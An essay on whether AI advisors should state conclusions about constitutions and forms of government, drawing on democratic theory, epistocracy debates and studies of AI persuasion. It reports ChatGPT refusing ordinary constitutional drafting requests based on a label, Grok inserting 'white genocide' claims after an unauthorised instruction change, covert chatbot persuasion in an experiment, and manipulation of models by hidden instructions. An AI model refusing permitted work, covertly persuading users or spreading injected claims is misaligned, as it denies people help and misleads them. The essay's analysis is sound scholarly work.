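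This leaves the question of who should stop such a majority. In January 1992 Algeria's army cancelled an election after an Islamist party won the first round. The coup's defenders said the party would have ended democracy. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people. Christiano would let an undemocratic body such as a court block a majority only if good evidence shows that the body protects basic rights more reliably. He cites research finding that robust democracies protect these rights significantly better than authoritarian states, and he asks how giving power to an even smaller minority could reliably protect people from a majority. So an advisor can deny that the vote was legitimate without recommending a coup.

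### Advice and decisions

Most of these arguments are about who decides, and an advisor that only gives an opinion hasn't decided anything. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, tries to justify obeying a law on the grounds that everyone had an equal say in making it and that disobeying it fails to respect that equality. That may be a good reason to comply once the vote is over, but it isn't a reason to keep quiet beforehand. The philosopher David Estlund similarly distinguishes having expertise from having authority over other people.

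Walzer says philosophers keep the same right as any other citizen to argue for their views. He calls a published book a gift to the people, who can adopt parts of it or ignore it. An advisor can therefore tell a Nepali voter that it thinks a parliamentary system would be safer, explain why, and leave the decision to the voter. Well-informed advisors do not help people who have to choose a constitution by hiding their conclusions.

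Still, Walzer's permission doesn't fully apply to a chatbot. His philosophers argue as fellow citizens, who may lose and must live with the result, while a chatbot can only offer advice as an outsider. Walzer was also wary of the philosopher who advises a ruler, "whispering in the ear of power", because a ruler can act on the philosopher's truth without persuading anyone else. An opinion that is harmless in a public debate could become policy overnight if a minister asks for it in private. A constitutional commission that consults an AI would avoid much of this problem by publishing its questions and the AI's answers.

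Advice could also undermine voters' equal say if one advisor influenced enough of them. A working group on AI constitutionalism observes in Lawfare, a legal website, that a few people control the leading models, which billions use, and choose those models' values. But equal votes have never meant equal influence. Democracies let newspaper editors and popular preachers speak even though they have more influence than most people. A chatbot can likewise have a view, but the scale of its influence is a reason to give arguments that users can check and to include the best case against that view.

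### Which steps AI could take on

The line between advice and decisions matters in practice because writing a constitution involves a lot of both. Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, examine this in *Should AI Write Your Constitution?* (2025). According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, AI can already write a constitution for any country. Albert and Frazier expect most people to feel that it shouldn't, because adopting a constitution is the greatest exercise of popular sovereignty.

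Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier reply that making a constitution is "a series of discrete steps" that need different amounts of popular participation. Humans and AI could work together on some steps, and AI could assist autonomously on others. They argue that constitutional designers *should* use AI, not just that they may. Both have advised on real constitutions. Their international survey of constitution writers informed their view of where AI should and shouldn't have a role, according to Acast's *Richard Albert & Kevin Frazier on Using AI to Draft Constitutions*, the page for a podcast on which they discussed the draft.

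Their test is useful because it depends on what makes each step legitimate. If a step counts only because the public takes part, having an AI do it instead defeats the step's purpose. But an AI can do much of the work in steps that mainly need knowledge or labour without taking anything from the public.

Suppose a country first teaches the public about the issues, then invites anyone to contribute ideas, has a smaller group deliberate and write a draft, and finally puts the draft to a public vote. Under Albert and Frazier's standard, AI could do a lot in the first stage, such as explaining the current constitution in each of the country's languages. In the second stage, it could sort people's proposals but should not invent them. It could help the drafters find contradictions between articles or compare their text with other constitutions. It should have no role in the final vote, because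 only the voters can ratify the draft.

The drafting stage is the hardest to classify, since technical help can involve political choices. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that AI's apparent objectivity in constitutional analysis can be deceptive. A related article in Lawfare reports that AI systems reversed their constitutional conclusions when users presented counterarguments, and adds that framing the question takes moral and political judgement. A drafter who asks for a "standard" emergency-powers clause has assumed that the country needs one. The AI would help more if it pointed out this assumption when supplying the clause.

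### Keeping models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, take a stricter position. They reviewed projects that used language models to support democratic discussion and decisions, mostly from the year or so after GPT-4 came out in 2023. They judged these projects by whether they served the purposes of democracy, which include giving people equal standing, authorising those who hold power over them, and letting citizens take part in public life. Democracy also helps opponents live together, allows people to change one another's minds, and draws on what many different people know.

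Some projects used models to summarise public opinion. This could make large consultations far more useful, and Nepal's task force is one body that could clearly benefit. But when researchers tried it on comments sent to a US government agency, the models often introduced small but significant changes of meaning. They also tended to pick out common points and miss rare but important ones. In a consultation on a constitution, a rare comment may come from a small minority explaining how a clause would harm it.

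Other projects asked a model to find agreement. In one, Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 used participants' opinions to write new statements meant to represent them better than the existing ones. Of the participants, 84 per cent said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali object that a statement may win support because it is vague, and that people were more willing to compromise in a low-stakes experiment than they would be in politics.

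Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that a language model's verdict gives the losers less reason to accept it than a majority vote does. Anyone can understand how a vote works and check the count, but nobody can check a model's verdict in this way. The verdict might differ if someone ran the model again, and in a real dispute people would have an incentive to manipulate the model with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali conclude that models are "the wrong kind of tool" for reconciling competing interests.

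Lazar and Manuali are also doubtful about AI agents that would vote on a person's behalf. One project tried to predict political preferences from a survey about Brazil's 2022 election. They argue that even if the predictions were perfect, voters would lose the chance to meet their opponents, change their minds and think of something new. They worry less about using AI to moderate online discussions, but they think most people's unwillingness to spend hours deliberating is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of moderators.

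Lazar and Manuali are much more hopeful about what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. Models could translate or simplify official documents, help citizens find the information they need, and answer conspiracy theories with arguments tailored to the believer. Most questions about constitutions that people ask a general chatbot belong to this sphere, so Lazar and Manuali's view leaves an advisor free to do a lot.

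Some of their complaints are about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which much stronger models have since replaced. Better summaries would remove one objection, and they acknowledge that careful work could make models good enough to extract insights from public consultations. But a more capable model would not give losing voters a procedure they could inspect. The disagreement with Albert and Frazier is therefore smaller than it looks. AI could do a constitutional commission's research without deciding anything, and the argument about losing voters gives no reason to forbid that. It does count against letting a model choose the compromise that goes into the text.

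### A constitution for Louisiana

In spring 2024, Louisiana's new governor, Jeff Landry, was calling for a new state constitution. In *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism*, Green (2025), a scholar of law and religion, describes asking ChatGPT to write one. She was worried about the governor's plans and pretended to want what she feared: a strong executive, less independent courts, and narrower rights, particularly on abortion and voting.

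ChatGPT refused, citing its ethical guidelines and suggesting that the request might promote "harmful or oppressive ideologies". Green then asked openly for an authoritarian constitution and added policing, public safety and gun ownership. ChatGPT refused again, more briefly, and didn't mention these additions. Next, she dropped the word "authoritarian" and asked about residents owning guns for their own protection, and the reply was even shorter. Exasperated, she asked about replacing the legislature with ChatGPT and finally got a fuller answer.

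She repeated the experiment in June 2025. This time ChatGPT answered the original request, which she entered twice, and gave two different answers. One included a strong executive but repeatedly emphasized constitutional limits. The other was a "hypothetical Louisiana State Constitution" with the features she wanted and a note that it was not an endorsed model. When she asked again for an authoritarian constitution, ChatGPT declined but offered to help if she was working on a political theory exercise or an alternate history.

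Green found the refusals consoling. She concluded that ChatGPT had shown respect for human rights and democracy, and that it could be a good teaching tool, though it hadn't solved her problems with the state government. She also asked who had told the AI that abortion and voting rights were "fundamental human rights". This question is central to the case for democratic deference, because a company in California had decided which constitutions a person in Louisiana could get help with.

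The experiment is small and the models are old, but it shows two ways a refusal can go wrong. First, ChatGPT treated the whole request as one thing. How much power a governor should have over state agencies is an ordinary question of institutional design, and Louisianans are entitled to settle it. Taking the vote from some of them is different, since it removes their say in later decisions. An advisor following Christiano could have drafted the provisions on the executive, explained what they would do to the courts, and objected to the restrictions on voting. Second, the 2025 results suggest that the label "authoritarian" mattered more than the contents. An advisor that reacts to the label will refuse a novelist who uses it and assist an official who knows to avoid it.

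A draft would have been only a proposal anyway. The legislature did not call a convention in 2024, and in March 2025 voters rejected a rewrite of the constitution's article on taxes and state finances by nearly two to one.

### Where deference gives little guidance

An advisor that always defers to existing procedures can help keep an unjust system in place. Albert makes this point about his own country in *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun Magazine, where he says the US Constitution "was wrong the day it was created". The Constitution protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and enslaved people had no say in that rule. If an abolitionist in 1790 had asked a deferential advisor how to ban the trade, it would have told them to wait until then.

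A defender can reply that the advisor should defer to the people and not to the current constitution, and that constituent power exists so that people can replace a bad constitution. Christiano adds that a majority loses its authority over a group that almost never gets its way, and proposes giving such groups partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. These are good replies, but to apply them, the advisor has to judge whether a process was fair enough to deserve deference, and it can't defer to the process on that question.

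Deference is even less useful in a country without elections. Christiano thinks outsiders should respect a society's decisions to the extent that the society is reasonably democratic, which gives them no reason to respect an absolute monarch's decree. But this doesn't tell an advisor whether the country should hold elections at once or build independent courts first, and the advisor can't ask the voters. It can still recommend steps that would let people decide for themselves. After the Nepali government fell in 2025, an advisor could have suggested a caretaker with narrow powers and an early election, without naming anyone for the job.

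"Let the people decide" also assumes that everyone knows who the people are. Marginal Revolution's *Can AI models consent to their own constitutions?* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo on what he calls constitutional theory's oldest paradox, that the people authorise the constitution but the constitution defines the people. In Liechtenstein, for example, women gained the national vote in 1984 through a referendum in which only men could vote. If the men had refused, as they had twice before, it would have been strange to say that the people of Liechtenstein had decided.

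Christiano answers that people should have an equal say if they have roughly equal stakes in a shared system of laws, schools and public services. He calls this a *common world*. Its members need not share a nationality, and he guesses that in many countries 80 to 90 per cent of the population belongs to a common world. He concedes that the boundaries of common worlds are fuzzy and that states often created them, sometimes by conquest, as with indigenous peoples in the Americas.

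The idea helps with people a state governs but doesn't allow to vote, but it helps less with secession. A majority in the region that wants to leave may vote yes while a majority of the whole country votes no, and people on both sides of the border have a stake in the outcome. An advisor that tells a user to respect the majority is therefore taking a side, because it is choosing which votes to count.

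## The case for honest analysis

If an advisor can't avoid taking a side, it can at least do so openly and give its reasons. Walzer's philosophers were free to argue for button A until the vote, and voters can only weigh arguments they have heard. People who favour honest analysis think an AI advisor should use the same freedom.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that even a true opinion needs opponents. If nobody disputes it, people hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it and eventually much of its meaning, and they may drop it at the first plausible argument against it. Mill's main example was Christianity, but belief in democracy can weaken in the same way. Someone who learned at school that democracy is best, and has never heard a capable defence of one-party rule, won't have much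 to say when someone online points to China's economic growth.

Mill thought a student can understand a theorem in geometry without hearing objections, because there are none. In politics, he thought, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever makes a rival opinion look right. So a bare "yes" to "Is democracy better than absolute monarchy?" would serve the user badly even if correct. The advisor would also have to explain why hereditary rule can look attractive, for instance because a king can plan decades ahead, and why that isn't enough.

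Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who believed them and would "do their very utmost for them". A balanced survey from a chatbot, with one dutiful paragraph per side, doesn't meet that standard either, and it doesn't show the user how a reasonable person might weigh the two sides. Mill also complained about thinkers who kept their convictions to themselves and gave the public arguments they didn't find convincing. A company that trains a model to withhold its conclusions about regimes risks producing a model that does the same.

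Mill accepted that some questions are settled as knowledge improves, and he wanted teachers to then find a way to press the objections as hard as a real opponent would. A capable language model could serve this purpose, since it can argue for monarchy as ably as most monarchists and then explain where it thinks the argument fails. It should also explain what the argument gets right. Mill listed democracy and aristocracy among the pairs of opinions that both need able defenders, because each side often has part of the truth, and he later proposed extra votes for educated citizens.

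### Judging a regime by its results

Mill's argument gives people a reason to debate forms of government but doesn't show that the debate has a right answer. Instrumentalists, who hold that only a regime's results can justify it, think there often is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this way of evaluating democracy with an intrinsic one, based on qualities of the method itself, such as the equal say that Christiano values.

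In *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004), the philosopher Richard Arneson begins with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that things should belong to the people who are good for them, and applies it to political power. He thinks no one is born with a right to rule, as nobles claimed to be, or with a right to an equal vote. In his view, people should have power exactly to the extent that giving it to them produces the best consequences overall.

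Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, imagines five strangers, three experienced climbers and two novices, roped together on a dangerous mountain. The novices want an equal vote on the route because their lives are at stake too. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, since nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes those decisions worse and harms others. The example is persuasive partly because all five want to get down alive and the climbers' records show who knows how. Citizens disagree about goals as well as means, and no one has a comparable record of choosing goals well.

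Arneson writes, "I am for democracy, on instrumental grounds," and doesn't conclude that experts should govern. Experts might make better laws and still produce worse results, for example if having the vote makes people more public-spirited. He adds that nobody knows how to build a neutral test of who has good moral judgement, and that finding a fault in democracy doesn't show that some alternative would do better.

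On this view, answering with a survey of opinions can mislead. A user who asks "Which form of government would be best for my country?" is asking what would happen under each available regime and how good or bad that would be. A reply that some people value stability and others value participation describes only what people think. If a patient asked which drug to take and the doctor described the range of opinion among doctors, the patient might reasonably infer that the drugs work about equally well. A user who sees two regimes given equal space may infer the same about them. OpenAI's warning about false neutrality applies here. A survey is the right reply when the user asks what people believe.

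An instrumentalist advisor would have to treat democracy as a conclusion that evidence could in principle overturn. Arneson accepts this and suggests that problems such as climate change may one day call for authoritarian solutions, though he doesn't claim that an attractive undemocratic regime is feasible now. A doubtful user has no reason to believe an advisor that would defend democracy whatever the evidence, though some readers will find the alternative alarming in a product used by millions.

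### Ends, means and costs

Results can't settle the matter until someone decides which results count. Arneson deliberately leaves this open, asking only that the standard be impartial. The sociologist Max Weber proposed a way for experts to be useful anyway in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*.

Weber thought that a speaker at a political meeting about democracy had a duty to take a side. He thought a professor lecturing on democracy should instead describe its forms, analyse how each one works and compare them with undemocratic systems, so that students can take a stand based on their own ideals. He also thought the professor should make students face facts inconvenient for their own party.

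His reason was partly practical. Students had to attend lectures for their careers and listen in silence, so a professor who preached politics met no opposition. This reason is weaker for an AI advisor because the user can argue back or close the app, although nobody else is in the conversation to contradict the advisor.

Weber's deeper reason was that ultimate values conflict in ways no evidence can resolve. In *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), he argued that an expert can still work out whether a means will achieve an end, what side effects it will have and which other values will be lost in pursuing the end. The expert can also show that someone's aims are inconsistent or out of reach. But the person who has to act must weigh all this and choose. Weber pointed out that doing nothing also favours some values over others, and that a compromise between left and right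 is no more scientific than either extreme.

A conditional recommendation, like the answer about Karki and Sampang, follows from this division of labour, though Weber would also have the advisor state what the user must give up. An advisor that answers this way makes claims that may prove false, and it can tell users that their favourite arrangement would defeat their own purpose, but it lets them choose that purpose.

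### A divided country chooses an electoral system

Imagine a country with 100 seats in parliament and three communities, each with its own party. The parties win 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the vote. The people drafting the constitution want stable cabinets but also broad representation. They are choosing between single-member districts and proportional representation, the two methods that Nepal combines.

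If the communities are evenly mixed across the country, the largest party comes first in every district and takes all 100 seats. It can form a cabinet without partners who might leave, but 55 per cent of voters elect nobody. Under proportional representation, the parties get 45, 35 and 20 seats. Every community is represented, but no party has a majority and any two can form one. A cabinet lasts only as long as its partners agree, and the smallest party can demand large concessions because either of the others could govern with it.

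If the drafters care most about durable cabinets, the advisor should recommend districts and accept that most voters may go unrepresented. If they care most about giving each community a voice, it should recommend proportional representation and accept coalition bargaining. The advisor should also ask where people live, because a community concentrated in one region would win some districts there. And it should look for ways to reduce the drawbacks of either choice. Germany's parliament, for instance, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties that agree only on removing the chancellor can't bring the government down. The empirical record determines how confidently the advisor can predict such effects.

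The words "stable" and "representation" already contain value judgements, even though this advice looks free of them. Northern Ireland was extremely stable if stability means long-lived cabinets. It replaced proportional representation with single-member districts for its parliament in 1929, and the Ulster Unionists formed every government from 1921 until 1972, when Britain suspended the parliament as violence spread. Arneson uses a version of this case to show that a Protestant majority could subordinate Catholics even though everyone had the vote. Drafters who ask for stability probably want people to stop killing each other, and value long-lived cabinets mainly as a means to that.

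Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves its three-member presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, which represents those communities at the expense of citizens who belong to none of them. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was discriminatory to bar two such citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, from standing. An advisor therefore has to ask what the drafters mean by aims such as representation before it recommends anything.

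Weber's division also fails when an aim is indefensible. An advisor could just as easily tell a user who wants to keep the smallest community out of power for ever, "if that is your aim, draw the districts this way". Weber considered the validity of ultimate values a matter of faith, which leaves the expert little to object to except the plan's drawbacks and inconsistencies. But the case against subjugating a fifth of the population is about as strong as moral arguments get, and an advisor that assessed the plan as an ordinary policy choice would be hiding a conclusion it had every reason to state. Arneson's instrumentalism rules the plan out because a standard that ignores one community's interests isn't impartial. Conditional recommendations suit choices between defensible aims, but if the aim itself is wrong, the advisor should say so unconditionally.

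### Why trust the conclusion?

Specialists disagree more about why democracy is justified than about whether it is, so a model's answer need not be just one more opinion. Arneson and Christiano, for example, still disagree about whether an equal say has value in itself. The political theorist Laura Valentini observes that contemporary liberals agree that only democratic arrangements can be just, but not on why democracy matters. She argues that justice requires democracy when people disagree deeply about justice, as they do in real politics.

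An advisor can be fairly confident in a recommendation that holds up under several theories. Arneson and Christiano would presumably both advise Norway against giving its king absolute power. The advisor should be less confident where the theories diverge, as they do on Arneson's mountain. The consensus Valentini describes is a consensus among liberals. A defender of rule by a carefully selected elite would reject it, and the advisor should say so and answer that defender's argument.

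Another worry is that a model's training may determine its conclusion, and the model may add the reasons afterwards. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

The origin of a belief doesn't make it false. Most Norwegians believe in democracy partly because they grew up in Norway, but their reasons may still be good. The reasons a model gives, however, may have had little to do with how it reached its answer, so users need to test the answer. They can change the country's name, reverse the order of the options, or object without offering a new argument. A conclusion based on reasons should survive these tests but change when a relevant fact changes. Lawfare described AI systems that reversed their constitutional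 conclusions when users pushed back, which is concerning. Agreement between several companies' models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models learned from much of the same text.

Stopping the model from stating opinions wouldn't remove the problem, because training also influences surveys meant to be neutral. Weber thought a teacher who claims to let the facts speak for themselves is pushing a political position in the most unfair way. Users can at least argue with an opinion the model has stated.

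### People may defer too readily

Even a sound conclusion can do harm if people stop thinking once they hear it. AI models are now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that they were more persuasive than opponents who included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

Supporters of honest analysis hope that users will check an advisor's reasons, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people advice on a moral dilemma, with or without an argument for it. People accepted the advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they believed the advice came from a human rather than a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people welcome advice because it gives them a way out of the dilemma.

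In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without access to AI advice declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask for advice declined only 3 per cent. In another, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones helped only a little.

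Constitutional design is very different from film trivia, and a good advisor would be right much more often. But a voter can't easily check a claim about coalition governments either. Mill held that people who can't answer the other side's reasons should suspend judgement, and these experiments suggest that a fluent answer makes them less likely to do so.

When an AI advisor declines to answer hard questions, it can change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of financial decisions with an AI that sometimes declined to advise. People who considered themselves experts became more willing to accept the advice it did give, while those who didn't tended to become less willing. If the same holds in politics, an advisor that avoids some questions would gain influence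 over confident users and lose it among those who most need help.

Better remedies address how people treat the advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people weigh an AI's output as one reason among others instead of letting it replace their own judgement. Warnings may help them do that. In two studies with 3,208 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning about AI persuasion reduced how far a chatbot moved people's political attitudes. An advisor could also ask users for their view first, or give the best opposing argument before its conclusion.

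### One answer for millions

Mill's views only partly support the case for honest analysis. He thought very few people were impartial enough to combine the truths on opposing sides, so it took a struggle between people who disagreed to combine them. If one advisor gave everybody who asked the same verdict on presidential government, fewer opponents would be left to test it, even if the verdict was right.

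How much this would narrow debate depends on how far chatbots move opinion in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because the subject never came up for 40 per cent of those users. A single conversation with a chatbot openly trying to persuade moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical ballot, the single conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion by about one point.

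The small effect is reassuring about a model with a slight lean, but less so about constitutional advice. A person who asks which electoral system to support has already raised the subject, so the open conversation is the closer comparison. But that chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, while an honest advisor would include the case against its own conclusion. The advisor's effect would probably be smaller, though it could still matter in a close referendum.

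Neutral answers can also narrow debate if millions of users get the same shortlist of respectable positions. Mill suggested that if either side of a great political question deserves extra encouragement, it is the one in the minority at that time and place. An AI advisor could follow him by giving the best unpopular argument more space than its popularity justifies, while still stating the advisor's own conclusion.

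### What an honest statement of confidence contains

An advisor's tone matters because people can pick up its confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement tracked the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was no longer involved. Admitting doubt plainly may help. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people were looking up information.

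The advisor should state its confidence in each claim separately, because a user who hears only "I'm fairly confident" can't tell what the confidence is about. In the divided country, the advisor might be nearly certain that proportional representation would put all three communities in parliament, since that follows from the arithmetic. It might be only moderately confident that the coalitions would last, and it should then say which countries it is relying on and how closely they resemble this one. Its view that representation matters more than durable cabinets is a value judgement, and it should say so and give its reasons. If it reports one overall level of confidence, the user may think the value judgement is as certain as the arithmetic.

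Percentages suit only those claims that events can test. If an advisor attaches 70 per cent to many predictions like "The first coalition will last four years", about seven in ten should come true, and researchers can check whether they do. No event will show whether democracy is better than monarchy, so a percentage there would be false precision. The advisor can instead explain which reasonable standards support its answer and which would reverse it.

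The statement should also include the best opposing argument, who holds it and what evidence would change the advisor's mind. For the divided country, that evidence might be a map showing that the smallest community lives almost entirely in one province. The advisor should mention that its training may have tilted its judgement in ways it can't detect. If it can't tell which system would work better, it should say "I don't know", because its users may otherwise forget that it can give that answer.

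## How the three views answer questions about who should vote

If asked whether voting should be limited to people who pass a civics test, most people in a democracy would immediately say no, but many would struggle to explain why. Immigrants to the United States must pass a civics test to become citizens, while people born there can vote without taking one. Every democracy also already restricts voting, at least by age.

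In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund suggested the name *epistocracy* for rule by those who know best. The word now covers any system that distributes political power by knowledge or competence, from Plato's philosopher kings to a short quiz at the polling station. Estlund opposes epistocracy but takes the case for it seriously.

### Extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and the educated to have several. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined two people with a joint interest in a business. If they disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it should be the one with the worse judgement. He also feared that manual workers, who would make up most of the electorate, would pass laws in their own interest.

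Mill would have given two or more votes to people in occupations that he took as a sign of intelligence, such as foremen and bankers, and to professionals and university graduates. Anyone, however poor, could have earned extra votes by passing a voluntary exam. He rejected wealth as a qualification, except as a temporary measure, because people get rich more through luck than merit. He also thought the educated should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else combined. He thought everyone is right to resent counting for nothing, but that only a fool resents hearing that somebody else knows more. Graduates of some British universities had a second vote, for separate university seats, until Parliament abolished those seats in 1948.

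Mill also considered and rejected a test very similar to the civics test. He wanted applicants to copy an English sentence and do a simple sum in front of the registrar, and he would have liked to require some knowledge of history and the country's institutions. But most people had no way to learn these subjects and nobody had a trustworthy way to examine them, so Mill expected such a test to produce "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". He thought it better to give the vote to everyone, or even to no one, than to let an official choose who could vote.

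An advisor that cites Mill in favour of a test should mention this, and probably also that he wanted to take the vote from people on poor relief, a restriction based more on financial contribution than on knowledge.

### The right to a competent electorate

Jason Brennan goes further than Mill and defends taking the vote away from people who know too little. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) begins with three juries. The first ignores the evidence, the second relies on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan argues that a court should not enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happens to be guilty.

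Brennan turns this into a *competence principle*, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly change their prospects, because of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Elections can lead to wars, recessions and prison sentences, and the losers can't opt out. Because voters have power over other people's lives as well as their own, Brennan thinks that power needs the same kind of justification as a juror's.

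Brennan's remedy in 2011 was an exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He was willing to let even three-year-olds vote if they could pass. He accepted for the sake of argument that the exam would also be unjust, since reasonable people would disagree about the pass mark. But voting ages also draw a crude line between the competent and the incompetent, and they trouble few people. Brennan judged the exam to be about as unjust as a voting age, and thought it worse to enforce the choices of an incompetent electorate.

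The jury comparison supports Brennan's case less than it appears to. Courts choose jurors at random from the public and remove the biased or plainly unfit, but they don't test jurors' knowledge of constitutional law. They make juries competent mostly by having them sit through the evidence, so the comparison supports informing voters more strongly than excluding them.

Brennan defended epistocracy at greater length in *Against Democracy* (2016). A draft passage of the book, posted on Bleeding Heart Libertarians as *Return of the Philosopher King?*, describes five versions. One is restricted suffrage, which the test question proposes, and another is Mill's plural voting. In an "enfranchisement lottery", a draw before each election selects thousands of people, and only those who then take part in exercises such as group deliberation can vote. Under an epistocratic veto, a qualified body can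 block laws that a democratic one has passed. In the last version, everyone takes a quiz when they vote, and officials weight the votes by score, perhaps after adjusting for race, income and sex.

A user who likes the purpose of a civics test might therefore prefer another way to achieve it. Lopez Guerra (2021), for example, defends the lottery against both democrats who accept only universal suffrage and epistocrats who prefer competence tests.

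Brennan is also less confident in epistocracy than his reputation suggests. He thinks there is good reason to presume that some workable epistocracy would outperform democracy, but he says there isn't yet enough evidence to prefer it, because nobody has tried the most promising versions.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund named his best-known reply in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough to justify ruling, Catholics would be entitled to govern everyone else if Catholicism were true, and a powerful enough church could act on its own judgment that it was. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including those who are wrong about other things. He doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those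 who don't could meet that standard.

Brennan agrees that experts have no right to rule, but says he needs only the weaker claim that incompetent people have no right to rule others. This avoids the fallacy as Estlund stated it but doesn't entirely avoid the problem. If 30 of every 100 adults fail the exam, the other 70 make laws for all 100, and the 30 can still ask who put the 70 in charge.

Those 30 have a stronger complaint under the argument from equal standing, which Waldron and Christiano develop, because the state has officially declared that their opinion doesn't count. Besides being an insult, exclusion has practical consequences. Mill observed that rulers have to consider voters' wishes but can choose whether to consider anyone else's, and are usually too busy to. He also compared people without a vote to the audience in a courtroom, who have little reason to form a view because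 the lawyers direct every argument at the jury. An exam meant to produce informed citizens could therefore leave those who failed knowing less than before.

An epistocrat can reply that bad laws also harm people's standing. The equal-standing argument is strongest when the gain from excluding people is small or doubtful, so it matters whether people who pass a voting test would vote any better.

### Who would pass?

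Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, but he denies that this justifies giving its educated members more power. His reason, called the *demographic objection*, is that educated people may also have traits that cancel the benefit of their education. For example, the people who sought out education might happen to be more racist than the rest, and stay that way.

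Estlund argues that adjusting the group of qualified voters to match the population by race, class and sex wouldn't solve the problem, because the group could still differ in ways nobody has thought to measure. He gives the deliberately odd example of educated people being more sexually frustrated and governing as puritans. On his view, he doesn't have to show that this is true, only that a reasonable person could suspect something of the kind, given how privileged electorates have behaved in the past. That sets a very low bar for objections. Someone could also reasonably suspect adults of hidden biases against children, and Estlund concedes in a footnote that the exclusion of children is a challenge to his argument.

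Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, make the point more rigorous with a comparison from medicine. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because people at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, political knowledge could improve every voter's choices, and the most knowledgeable voters could still choose worse than the rest.

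Their most convincing example is a test on the candidates and their positions. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study for the test. Those who already know the answers are often partisans who enjoy reading things that confirm their views. The test would then admit partisans and exclude open-minded people. Brennan had answered earlier versions of the objection by arguing that voters don't generally vote out of self-interest, but these partisans can be biased without being selfish.

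Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has a good reason to expect the people who pass a voting test to vote better. They don't claim that universal suffrage gives better results. To find out whether it does, a researcher would need to know which option was correct in a long series of elections, and people disagree about that. An advisor that cites them should be just as wary of claiming that a test would make decisions worse.

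Voting well also takes good intentions, and *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) points out that a suffrage exam can't detect them, since a corrupt lawyer could get full marks.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a crowd of mediocre judges can beat a few good ones. His theorem makes four assumptions:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
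- Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly.
- *p* is greater than one half.
- The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely.

For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. These add up to 0.896, so a majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time.

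| Voters | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | about 90% |
| 101 | 60% | about 98% |
| 101 | 45% | about 16% |
| 1,001 | 45% | less than 0.1% |

The example in which 101 ordinary voters beat the three experts counts against the civics test only if each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is usually wrong, and adding voters makes it more likely to be wrong. Brennan thinks real electorates may be like this. He cites research by Bryan Caplan, who found that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, and concludes that if such findings are correct, voters do worse than they would by guessing.

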